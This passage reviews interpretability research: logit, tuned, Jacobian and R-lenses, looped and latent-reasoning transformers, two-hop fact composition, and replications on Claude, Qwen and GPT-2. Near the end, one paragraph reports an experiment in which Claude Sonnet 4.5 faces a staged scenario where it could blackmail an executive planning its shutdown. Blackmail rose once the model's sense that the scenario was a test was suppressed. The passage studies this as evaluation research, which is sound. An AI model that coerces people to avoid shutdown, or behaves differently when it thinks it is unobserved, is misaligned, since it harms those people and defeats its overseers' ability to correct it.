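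If an unpractised first fact and an unpractised second fact caused errors independently, the other columns would put the four models' OO accuracy at about 94, 82, 77 and 73 percent. Their actual scores are about 10 to 28 points lower, so the two difficulties seem to make each other worse. This may be because a bridge state from an OOD fact is slightly inaccurate, and the upper layers handle this less well when they have never practised the second fact.

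The natural-language data are real facts, selected to be unusually densely connected. Zhang and colleagues started from the 100 best-connected people in Wikidata5M, a collection of Wikidata facts, and kept their neighbors, which gave 14,995 entities. They chose a dense selection because ordinary collections contain too few two-hop combinations per fact for grokking. A widely used set of two-hop questions has only about 0.5 per fact. They also limited any one answer to a fifth of the queries with the same pair of relations, which makes guessing from the relations less likely to succeed. The paper reports no results for an ordinary transformer trained on the same data, so it is hard to tell how much of the 74 to 79 percent on IO queries comes from sharing weights.

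In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues found the same benefit on symbols. A block of four layers never learned OO queries when the model ran it once, but learned them when the model ran it twice. Running it four times cut the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000.

### The looped model through the lens

The lens curves for Zhang and colleagues' looped model resemble those for the ordinary one. The bridge is readable at S[5, r1], and r2 gives way to t from layer 6, the second layer of the second pass. The lens therefore shows the second hop starting at the same layer in both models, even though the ordinary model nearly always fails on IO queries and the looped model answers 97 percent of them correctly. The lens can locate the second hop, but it can't show which facts the upper layers can use there.

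Comparing hidden states directly did reveal a difference. When the model processes the single fact (b, r2, t), b is an input token, whereas in a two-hop query b exists only as a hidden state at the position of r1. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the state after layer 1 for the single fact and the state after layer 5 for the two-hop query, because each is the first layer of its pass.

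| State compared | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge b | −0.003 | 0.81 |
| Relation r2 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

In the ordinary model, the two states for b show no similarity by this measure. In the looped model they are close, so the weights that retrieve a fact on its own can also retrieve it as the second hop. A return to the original embeddings does not fully explain the match, because before the second pass begins, the relation's state is less similar to its embedding in the looped model (0.31) than in the ordinary one (0.41).

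Training can produce part of this effect without sharing weights. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the weights separate but also trained the upper four layers on all single facts, feeding the embeddings directly into layer 5. IO accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent, but OI accuracy was only about 6 percent, compared with more than 80 percent after ordinary training, and OO accuracy was about 4 percent. When they instead trained the lower and upper halves separately on single facts, OI accuracy reached 25 percent and OO accuracy 15 percent, while IO accuracy stayed high. Giving the upper layers the missing facts is therefore enough for IO queries, but it can disrupt the agreement between bridge states that OI queries depend on.

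### Missing facts or unfamiliar inputs?

Wang and colleagues attributed the failure to the model not storing OOD facts in its upper layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between what those layers learn and what two-hop queries require. For the ordinary model, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Storing a fact in layers 6 to 8 in a usable way means having weights there that turn the states for b and r2 into t, and under both explanations such weights are missing for OOD facts. Zhang and colleagues also offer a reason why training on single facts doesn't produce them.

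The accounts would differ if the upper layers contained a fact but could retrieve it only from a different kind of input. Zhang and colleagues' main remedies don't test for this case, because training on hidden states supplies both the fact and the right kind of input, and sharing weights gives the upper layers the stored facts and also pushes the inputs of the two passes towards a common form.

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating them. They trained a looped transformer on two sets of 500 entities, with two-hop training queries for only one set. The model recalled every individual fact in one pass, so the weights available to the second pass stored the facts it needed. After the first pass, the lens gave the correct bridge a probability of 1.000 for both sets. Yet the model correctly answered 71.1 percent of new queries about the practised set and 8.3 percent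 of queries about the other.

They then changed the bridge state between the two passes, without any further training:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding of the lens's top word

The embedding was normalized first. Setting α to 0.1 raised accuracy on the unpractised set from 8.3 to 25.9 percent. With α at about 0.5, accuracy was close to 100 percent on both sets. The model had both the fact and the right bridge, but the bridge was in a form that the second pass handled badly. Before the change, the cosine similarity between the bridge state and its embedding was only 0.27 for the unpractised set and 0.33 for the practised set.

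This is strong evidence that the form of a state can block the second hop even when the lens decodes the state perfectly. It doesn't show that form is the only problem in an ordinary transformer, where nothing gives the upper layers a copy of the facts. Johnston and colleagues found further evidence that missing copies are part of the problem. They withheld seven different parts of two-hop questions from training, including particular second facts, and the pattern of successes and failures always matched that of a model with a separate store of facts for each hop.

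Timing is another possible cause. Kohli and colleagues found that in an ordinary 8-layer model, the bridge b was readable by about layer 5 for ID facts but only at layer 7 or later for OOD facts, and concluded that it came too late for the second hop. Wang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues had both read OOD bridges at layer 5, perhaps because they trained their models further. Timing can't be the full explanation, though, because the model also fails on IO queries, whose bridges come from ID facts and appear on time.

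Changing the training data can also make the forms agree. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, point out that single facts don't force a model to treat b as the same thing when it is an output and when it is an input. They added examples in which the model sees b and has to return b. Without any two-hop training, ordinary transformers then answered nearly all two-hop queries when there was only one possible first relation, though accuracy fell as the number of relations grew to nine. However, their analysis suggests that the models had learned to associate h directly with t, so success on unpractised combinations doesn't prove that a model carried out the second hop.

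Storing facts in suitable layers did not enable a pretrained model to combine them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about people's spouses and birthplaces. They trained only the early layers on the spouse facts and only a later group of layers on the birthplace facts, then trained the whole model on two-hop questions about other people. The model still couldn't answer new two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step. This staged training also weakened its recall of single facts, and the model may never have learned a general second hop, so the failure has more than one possible explanation.

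Balesni and colleagues also tried to create a readable bridge by adding a training loss that rewarded the model when the logit lens, applied to layer 10 at the end of the description, gave b a high probability. The model still could not combine the new facts.

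## Models that compute in hidden states without writing out steps

Language models often do better on multi-step problems when they write out the steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Some newer designs aim for the same benefit without the text. Latent chain-of-thought models produce a few vectors in place of the written steps, and looped transformers run the same layers several times before answering. Because neither design writes out its steps, researchers use the logit lens to look for them. They mostly use artificial tasks where each step has a known correct value and each value is a single token, so they can mark each readout right or wrong.

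### Repeated multiplication in six vectors

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation), which trains one network in two modes. The network writes out every intermediate value before the answer when it acts as the teacher, and produces six vectors instead when it acts as the student. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

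The task takes a list of numbers x_1, x_2 and so on, each from 1 to 49. It starts with v_1 = x_1 and repeats

v_k = v_(k−1) × x_k + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50

A two-hop query has three inputs, so v_2 is the only intermediate value and v_3 is the answer. Liang and Pan applied the lens at every position and averaged the correct value's probability over all three layers and all test queries. On two-hop queries, v_2's average probability was between 0.36 and 0.71 at the six vectors. Linear probes could already recover v_2 after the second layer at the marker just before the vectors.

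They used two interventions to test whether the answer depends on these states. In the first, they let the answer position attend to only one of the eight positions made up of the six vectors and the markers on either side. In the second, they replaced one state with the corresponding state from a query that had the same last input but a different v_2.

| Position | Accuracy when only this one of the eight is visible | Answer becomes the other query's after a swap here |
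|---|---|---|
| Marker before the vectors | 5% | 90% |
| First vector | 87% | 80% |
| Second vector | 97% | 72% |
| Fifth vector | 47% | 0.5% |
| Sixth vector | 28% | 0% |
| Marker after the vectors | 4% | 0% |

The model seems to form v_2 early and pass it to the answer position mainly through the first four vectors. The marker before the vectors matters because the vectors build on it, but the answer position gets almost nothing from it directly. The sixth vector alone supports 28 percent accuracy, compared with 2 percent for guessing. Swapping it changes no answers, presumably because the earlier vectors still supply the original v_2, so a state can contain usable information even when swapping it has no effect.

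The last input, x_3, takes a different route. Attention carries it straight to the answer position, where the model combines it with v_2. When Liang and Pan corrupted x_3, restoring the clean vectors recovered no answers, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of them. So the model answers two-hop queries in two steps, the first in the vectors and the second at the answer position.

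### Which values disappear in longer chains

On three-hop queries, the lens showed both v_2 and v_3 in most training runs and only v_3 in the others. On queries with four to 31 hops, it usually showed only the last value before the answer, and sometimes the last two. In seven-hop queries, for example, v_6 appeared in the early vectors and v_7 in the later ones, with no clear sign of v_2 to v_5. Giving the model up to 20 vectors didn't reliably make the earlier values appear.

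Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic. If an input shares a factor with 50, multiplying by it sends several different values to the same result. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 have this effect, and after each one, some differences between earlier values no longer affect the answer.

The inputs 7, 3, 10, 5 and 8 give an extreme case:

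| Value | Calculation | Readout of a stepwise solver | Readout of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_2 | 7 × 3 + 1 = 22 | 22 in the early vectors | No 22 |
| v_3 | 22 × 10 + 1 = 221, remainder 21 | 21 in the middle vectors | No 21 |
| v_4 | 21 × 5 + 1 = 106, remainder 6 | 6 in the late vectors | 6 |
| v_5 | 6 × 8 + 1 = 49 | 49 at the answer position | 49 at the answer position |

The shortcut works because (10 × v_2 + 1) × 5 + 1 leaves a remainder of 6 for any v_2. A model that recognizes 10 followed by 5 can start from 6 and ignore the first two inputs. Both solvers answer 49, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy. Most queries don't cancel the effect of earlier inputs this completely, but the CODI model's readouts on longer chains look like the last column.

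With a prime modulus such as 41, no input maps different values to the same result. The same five inputs give 34, and changing the first from 7 to 8 changes the answer to 4, whereas at modulus 50 it would still be 49. At modulus 41, the lens no longer showed even the last intermediate value. That is weak evidence about how the model reasons, because the model mostly failed at the task. Its accuracy over all lengths up to 31 hops was 9 percent, compared with 44 percent at modulus 50.

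Comparing other moduli supports the explanation better. Accuracy was 91 percent at modulus 48, where two thirds of the inputs merge values, and 20 percent at modulus 49, where only an eighth do. Liang and Pan also replaced the arithmetic with random lookup tables over 50 states. On five-hop queries, the lens showed the whole chain when every table merged states, only late values when some did, and no clear chain when none did. The first result qualifies the explanation, since the model went through every step even though the task allowed shortcuts.

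### A word problem with two readable steps

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues applied the lens to a larger CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. In one of their problems, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth.

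They then replaced each of these vectors with an average over other prompts. Accuracy stayed the same if those prompts had the same intermediate value as the original prompt and fell if they had a different one. Averaging removes most of what is particular to any one prompt, so this is good evidence that the vectors matter because of the values they contain.

The model doesn't always need these vectors, though. On a standard set of school word problems, it scored 41.6 percent with the vectors and 36.7 percent when it had to answer immediately. The intermediate values were also highly probable in the readout when the final answer was wrong. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that two latent reasoning models depended on their vectors even less on logic problems, where they could almost always give the same answers without them. On tasks that did require the vectors,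 the expected steps could be decoded for 65 to 93 percent of correct answers. A model can therefore contain readable intermediate values and also have a way to get the answer directly from the question.

### Looped transformers, read after every pass

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) compared two looped transformers on longer versions of the two-hop task in *Beyond the Training Horizon*. Each query gives a starting entity h and a series of relations r1, r2, r3 and so on, which lead through bridge entities b1, b2, b3 and so on to the answer t. Both models have three layers and were trained only on final answers, for queries of at most 11 hops.

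To follow an entity from pass to pass, they calculated

P(p, j, k) = average over queries of the lens probability of b_k at position j after pass p

Plotting the readout for every position shows where and when each entity appears. Because a readout can fade after its peak, the reported value was often the highest over all passes.

The first model receives the input again on every pass and runs one pass per input token, so it never trained with more than 12 passes. The second receives the input once and trained with a random number of passes between 2 and 8, regardless of query length.

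| | One pass per input token | Random number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Where b_k becomes readable | Answer position, after pass k | Position of the k-th relation |
| Speed | One hop per pass | One or two positions per pass |
| Readouts on 14-hop queries | Correct entity on top in 100% of cases | b12 and b13 peak at about 0.9 |
| Final accuracy at 11 hops | 100% | 97% |
| Final accuracy at 19 hops | 70% | 41% |
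| Final accuracy at 29 hops | 2% | 3% |

Both models can therefore handle queries somewhat longer than those in training by repeating a step they have learned, but they fail on longer ones. The second model's accuracy figures are biased upward because Liang and colleagues chose the best number of passes for each length after seeing the results. Doubling the passes from 15 to 30 lowered that model's accuracy on 19-hop queries from 41 percent to 23 percent.

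State swaps confirmed that the readable entities affect the computation. In the first model, the swap replaced the state at the answer position with one from another query, the same kind of swap Ye and colleagues used. At hop 14, three hops beyond the training limit, the model then applied the original query's next relation to the other query's entity in 95 percent of cases.

In the second model, the researchers replaced the state at the fifth relation with the state from a query with the same relations but a different starting entity. The final answer followed the new entity's chain in 73 percent of cases, compared with a normal accuracy of 86 percent. The swapped state couldn't have already contained that answer, because the fifth position has no access to the later relations.

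Liang and colleagues also used swaps to help locate the breakdown in the first model. They took the answer-position state from a 19-hop query and inserted it at the same pass of a 29-hop query that began with the same 19 relations. Accuracy on the next hop, averaged over hops 12 to 19, rose from 5.5 to 84 percent. The states for those relations were the same in both queries, so the answer-position state must have deteriorated in the longer one.

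Their most important result for the lens is that a state can remain readable after the model can no longer use it. In the second model, they copied the state for b2 to a later position and checked whether the model applied the next relation there. The correct next entity reached an average probability of 0.65 when the copied state was freshly computed, but only 0.04 when it came from five passes later, although the lens still ranked b2 first in 97 percent of those cases. Adding the average difference between fresh and old states raised the probability to 0.70. Fu and colleagues had found a similar gap between readable and usable bridges in their looped two-hop model.

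### What a missing value can mean

The first looped model also solved the multiplication task at modulus 50 on chains longer than it had trained on, but its early intermediate values were hard to read until near the end. A value that is hard to read might be at another position, be stored in a form the lens can't read, or never have been computed.

The easiest test is to check other positions and passes. In the second looped model, someone who read only the answer position could miss the whole chain. In another model of the same design, someone who read only the last pass could miss many of the correct entities. Their average probability at their own positions was only 0.07 after that pass, though many had been easy to read a few passes earlier. The model still answered 95 percent of queries correctly.

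A trained probe can find values stored in a form that the logit lens doesn't read. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained looped transformers to follow a shuffled cycle of 16 nodes for a given number of hops. Linear probes recovered every node along a four-hop path in most training runs, while the logit lens tracked every hop in only one run per setting. To check that the probes weren't producing this result themselves, the researchers subtracted the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels from that of the original probes.

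Whether a value shows up in a hidden state can depend on the choice of lens. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model, on arithmetic questions. At the last of its four repeated layers, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "unity". When they first passed the same state through the model's two final layers, the top predictions were digits. On 67 problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result didn't rise through the ranking of predicted tokens before the answer did, and they found little evidence of stepwise reasoning. But they didn't use probes or interventions, so the steps may have been there in a form they didn't test for.

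A model may also store only part of a value. In the worked example, the step that multiplies by 10 needs only the remainder, 2, from dividing v_2 by 5. The lens has no token for "any number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5", and a probe trained to recover the full value of v_2 would also do poorly. A probe trained on the remainder would show whether the model had kept only that part.

It is hardest to show that a model never computed a value. In one of Sesodia and colleagues' runs, the model reached the eighth node by its tenth pass, although probes never recovered nodes 2 to 7. The model may have skipped them, for example by working out where two hops lead from each node, then four, then eight. However, the probes read only the position just before the answer, so the missing nodes may have been represented at other positions.

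A swap can give a clearer result if the two methods would produce different answers. In the worked example, we could replace the state that should hold v_3 = 21 with a state from another query that holds 22. A stepwise solver would calculate 22 × 5 + 1 = 111, which leaves 11, and 11 × 8 + 1 = 89, which leaves 39. The shortcut would still give 49. An answer of 39 would be strong evidence for the step even if the lens had never shown 21. An answer of 49 would be harder to interpret, because the swap might have missed the right position or, as with CODI's sixth vector, another state might have supplied the same value.

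The result also depends on the donor query. When Sesodia and colleagues inserted states from a query about the same cycle with a different starting node, the model gave the donor query's answer every time, as long as the swap came late enough. When the donor query used a different cycle, the model should have continued from the donor's node along the original query's cycle, but it did so in only one of five runs. In the other runs, the state probably held information besides the current node, such as which cycle it came from.

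## The Jacobian lens: intermediate concepts in Claude and in open models

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for how a model's internal coordinates drift from layer to layer, but it is trained to match the final prediction, so it tends to show the answer instead of the step before it. To avoid this, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in the 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens multiplies a hidden state by a matrix of average derivatives before the usual decoding. They tested it mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other researchers have since fitted it to open models.

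### Averaging the effect of a small change

Suppose we add a tiny amount to one coordinate of the hidden state after layer l at position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the last hidden state, both at position t and, through attention, at later positions. A Jacobian is the matrix that lists these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the last state per unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier one. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues compute

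J_l = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

where t′ is the position of the last state. They use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. The readout is

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is exactly the logit lens. In practice, they take the derivative of the second-to-last layer's output, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

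Averaging matters because a derivative from one prompt mixes what a state could make the model output in general with what the model is about to do with that state in that prompt. A toy model shows the difference. Let the hidden state have one coordinate, x, for "spider" and another for "eight", with W_U as the identity and no normalization. The later layers keep x and add 4 × max(0, x − 1) to the "eight" coordinate, so they retrieve the number only when the animal is clearly present. x is 2 in 1 percent of the text and 0 elsewhere. The table shows five ways of reading the middle state (2, 0).

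| Readout | Logit for spider | Logit for eight | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own final state | 2 | 4 | eight |
| Logit lens | 2 | 0 | spider |
| Linear map fitted to final states | 2 | 4 | eight |
| Derivative from this prompt alone | 2 | 8 | eight |
| Derivative averaged over all the text | 2 | 0.08 | spider |

The fitted map has only two kinds of state to match, and a slope of 2 matches both. The derivative of the "eight" coordinate is 4 when a spider is present and 0 otherwise, so its average is only 0.04.

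Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda argues that a fitted map captures what the model usually later computes from a concept, whereas an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger that computation. The toy model supports only part of this argument. On the spider prompt, the later layers are already retrieving the number, and even a tiny change in x alters it. "Eight" disappears from the readout because few other prompts trigger the same lookup.

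The choice of text matters because a J-lens fitted mostly on two-hop queries might, like the tuned lens, show the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

Averaging over later positions helps in a different way, by picking up words that are likely to come up soon but unlikely to come next, such as "basketball" after "Michael Jordan". Nanda points out that J-lenses restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from including later positions.

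Each part of the method has a precedent. The decoding step comes from the logit lens and the per-layer map from the tuned lens. Hernandez and colleagues had already averaged Jacobians over a few examples to get a map for a single relation, such as the one linking "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Li and colleagues had used the logit lens to decode bridge entities and changed answers by patching along the decoded directions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge all of this work. They contribute by averaging a state's effect on everything the model might say, and by testing the resulting directions much more widely.

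### The three lenses on known intermediates

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth from 0 to 100. They compared the lenses on a two-hop question about a planet's color, with Mars as the bridge entity and red as the answer. With the J-lens, the top word was "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared in some of its readouts, but only at lower ranks.

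For a larger comparison, they wrote six sets of prompts in which the model should compute a known word that is not in the prompt and is not the next token. The sets covered two-hop facts, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhymes the model has to plan, and misspelled words. They applied each lens at one position per prompt, chosen in advance, and counted a hit at any layer. They scored each lens by the area under its pass@k curve on a logarithmic axis.

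| Test | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intermediate | Best on all six sets | Close behind on two-hop facts and unnamed concepts, well behind on the rest | Worst of the three |
| Effect of removing the intermediate's direction, two-hop facts | About twice the KL divergence of the others | About half the J-lens's | About half the J-lens's |
| Swapping the intermediate for another | Changes the answer most often | Less often | Less often |
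| Predicting the model's next token | Worst through most of the network | In between | Best at every depth |

The tuned lens recovered almost none of the unnamed concepts or rhymes. The readout positions for both come just before a period or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token well will mostly show punctuation.

These tests differ in how much they prove. A hit at any layer shows that the word appears somewhere, which may not be where the model computes it. The removal test measures any change in the output, and J-lens vectors are by construction directions that strongly affect the output, so a large KL divergence partly results from how the vectors are defined. The swap test is better evidence because the output must change to one particular new answer.

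The J-lens predicts the next token badly because that prediction depends on how the model uses its state in the current context, and averaging removes most of that information. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, since the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed the steps leading to it.

They still find the logit lens "quite useful in practice". It needs no fitting, and from about layer 62 onwards it shows much the same content as the J-lens. The differences between the two are most useful between layers 38 and 58, where the J-lens often shows concepts that the logit lens misses.

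The comparison also showed a weakness of the tuned lens in early layers. Up to about layer 33 of Sonnet 4.5, its learned matrix was close to the identity, and removing its learned offset made its readouts nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions in those layers came from the offset, which is the same for every prompt. The offset is therefore a likely source of the common words that Gupta and colleagues saw in early tuned-lens readouts of other models.

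### Swapping one concept for another

The J-lens gives each vocabulary token a direction in the hidden state, the token's row of W_U J_l. To replace spider with ant, Gurnee and colleagues place the two directions side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺ h

new h = h + V(c_swapped − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state, and c_swapped holds the same two numbers in reverse order. If the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the state is (2, 0.5, 3), the new state is (0.5, 2, 3). Whatever the third coordinate stores stays the same. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

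On 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the bridge for another from the same category made the matching answer the top prediction in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the bridge took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the bridge before it had the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap changed the answer directly, which could happen if the direction for "spider" also partly represented "eight".

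Arithmetic gives a clearer test. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in later and later layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues replaced different intermediate results with the same wrong number, 63. Replacing 42 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the swap had only made a particular word more likely in the output, both replacements should have favoured the same word.

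The J-lens did not expose every step. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to rely on parts of the state that the lens doesn't read.

Swaps can also test the readable part of a hidden state separately from the rest. Lincroft and colleagues' Eiffel Tower experiment could not do this because it patched the whole state. For each bridge entity, Gurnee and colleagues averaged hidden states over prompts that implied it in different ways, and subtracted the average for all the entities. They then split the resulting vector into a readable part, which was a combination of 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance. They swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

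| What they swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens directions | 60% |
| The readable part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the readable part held at its original value | 6% |

The lens therefore misses most of what distinguishes one bridge from another in the hidden state, but the small readable part has most of the effect on the answers to these queries. The rest acts mainly by changing the readable part in later layers.

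### Readable concepts that the model does not use

In other tasks, a concept can be just as readable but have no effect. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, "Spanish" was readable about equally often in all of these tasks.

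Claude can also use information that the lens does not show. When it continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, although no number appeared in the readouts. When researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and a swap changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. Claude had information about the line's length in both cases, but put it into a form the lens could read only when the question required it.

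The researchers suggest that readable concepts matter when the model has to pass a result to whatever operation the prompt requires, while routine processing can bypass them. They compare this to global workspace theory, which describes conscious access in humans, but take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. They say they cannot yet predict which tasks will depend on readable concepts.

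Swaps work better for some kinds of concept than for others. In one test, researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts with four different questions about each. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for number words. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. The model may handle small numbers somewhere else, or represent them along directions that differ from those of the number tokens.

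### What held up on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts. They had to write new test sets because the model is weaker than Claude. They scored the readouts using the harmonic mean of the ranks, which is 1 divided by the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

| Prompt set | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Other languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
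| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Unnamed concepts | Low scores, though related words ranked well above others |
| Two-hop facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the bridge |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counts the unnamed concepts as a success because the test accepted only one word per passage. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the replication or from the weaker model.

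The two-hop result matters most for following bridge entities. One prompt was "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", where the bridge is France and the answer is Paris. Nanda suggests the vector for Paris may be roughly the vector for France plus a general "capital city" direction. A model could then compute in parallel that the answer is French and that it is a capital, and add the two without taking the hops in order. Even then, swapping France for another country would change the answer.

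If France and Paris both expressed one shared "French" component, swapping either should work equally well at the same layers. In Claude, the bridge swap worked at earlier layers, which is evidence against this explanation. On some Qwen prompts, the two swaps were about equally effective. Nanda thinks the facts Qwen could answer were too easy, which is plausible, but this replication still did not confirm the two-hop result.

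Nanda still accepts the paper's main claims and finds other evidence more persuasive. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continues "Prepared to face the coming fight." Before Claude writes the second line, the J-lens already shows "fight". Swapping it for "light" changes the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme affects the choice of the word before it. That would be hard to explain if the swap merely promoted the word "light".

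Interventions on longer generated text are less convincing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its middle layers, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 cases. Nanda points out that removing these directions may only stop the model from writing such words, and a model that never writes "this is a test" will reason differently from then on. The experiment shows that the directions affect the behavior, but it doesn't show whether they do so through a silent belief or through what the model writes.

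In the Qwen work, single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", also ranked high in the readout on puns, crossword clues and lines of verse whose genre wasn't yet clear. Steering the model away from these tokens made it miss puns and rhymes more often, but the evidence for their role is preliminary because steering can damage a model in many ways. Still, the readout seems to show a task the model generated itself, rather than an entity like Mars.

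### A poor result on GPT-2

In an informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This was to be expected from the Claude results, where the J-lens was also the worst next-token predictor. More surprisingly, it also did worse than the logit lens on tokens up to five places ahead, where averaging over later positions should help. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

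The test used no prompts with known intermediates, so it doesn't show which lens is better at finding a bridge entity in GPT-2. The logit lens also works unusually well on this model, which leaves less for a correction to fix.

In the replication, much of the lenses' apparent success in early layers came from a preference for common tokens. Both lenses reuse the bias in the model's final normalization, and the amount this bias adds to each token's logit correlated at 0.66 with the log of the token's frequency. Subtracting that amount worsened the target's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to about 41,000 for the J-lens, so the logit lens still ranked the target higher.

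One variant of the J-lens kept only the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries. Judged by ranks alone, it seemed to be an improvement at 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top words were only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens ranks single tokens, so it shows "black" for blackmail and "phot" for photosynthesis. Many models split numbers into digits, so they have no single token for an intermediate result such as 22. The readout is also an unstructured list, which may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

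The paper's template lens, which handles words of several tokens, avoids the first problem. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the J-lens on bridge entities of one to four tokens. The J-lens found single-token bridges well but did much worse as names got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Using templates to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens directions for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not change the answer this way.

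The template lens needs a list of words in advance and a few hundred passages for each. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, includes a template lens for Qwen 3.6 27B with 13,174 entries, such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand".

The paper's oracle lens replaces the list with a second model that proposes short phrases. Training rewards this model when the phrases' template directions together reconstruct the hidden state. On a prompt that mentioned a large overdose of a painkiller, one of its phrases was "this dosage be toxic". Such phrases are easier to interpret than separate tokens, but the method requires training two extra models, and its phrases explained on average only 31 percent of the variance in the rescaled hidden states.

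### The R-lens: clearer readouts in early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens shows mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what they hold. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. The R-lens has the same form as the J-lens but changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network, because errors can build up over many layers.

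The changes come from layerwise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. There are three of them in an ordinary transformer:

- The R-lens treats the scaling factor in each normalization as a constant, as direct logit attribution usually does.
- A common activation function multiplies its input z by a factor between 0 and 1 that itself depends on z. The R-lens treats this factor as constant. At z = −2 the factor is 0.12, but the ordinary derivative is −0.09, because raising z slightly lowers the output there. The R-lens uses 0.12.
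- Many feed-forward blocks multiply two values together. If they are 3 and 2, the output is 6, but multiplying each value by its derivative credits 6 to both, or 12 in total. The R-lens halves each share.

With these modifications, the matrix no longer gives the average effect of a real small change to the state. The R-lens therefore lacks the J-lens's clearest justification, and the case for it depends on how well it performs.

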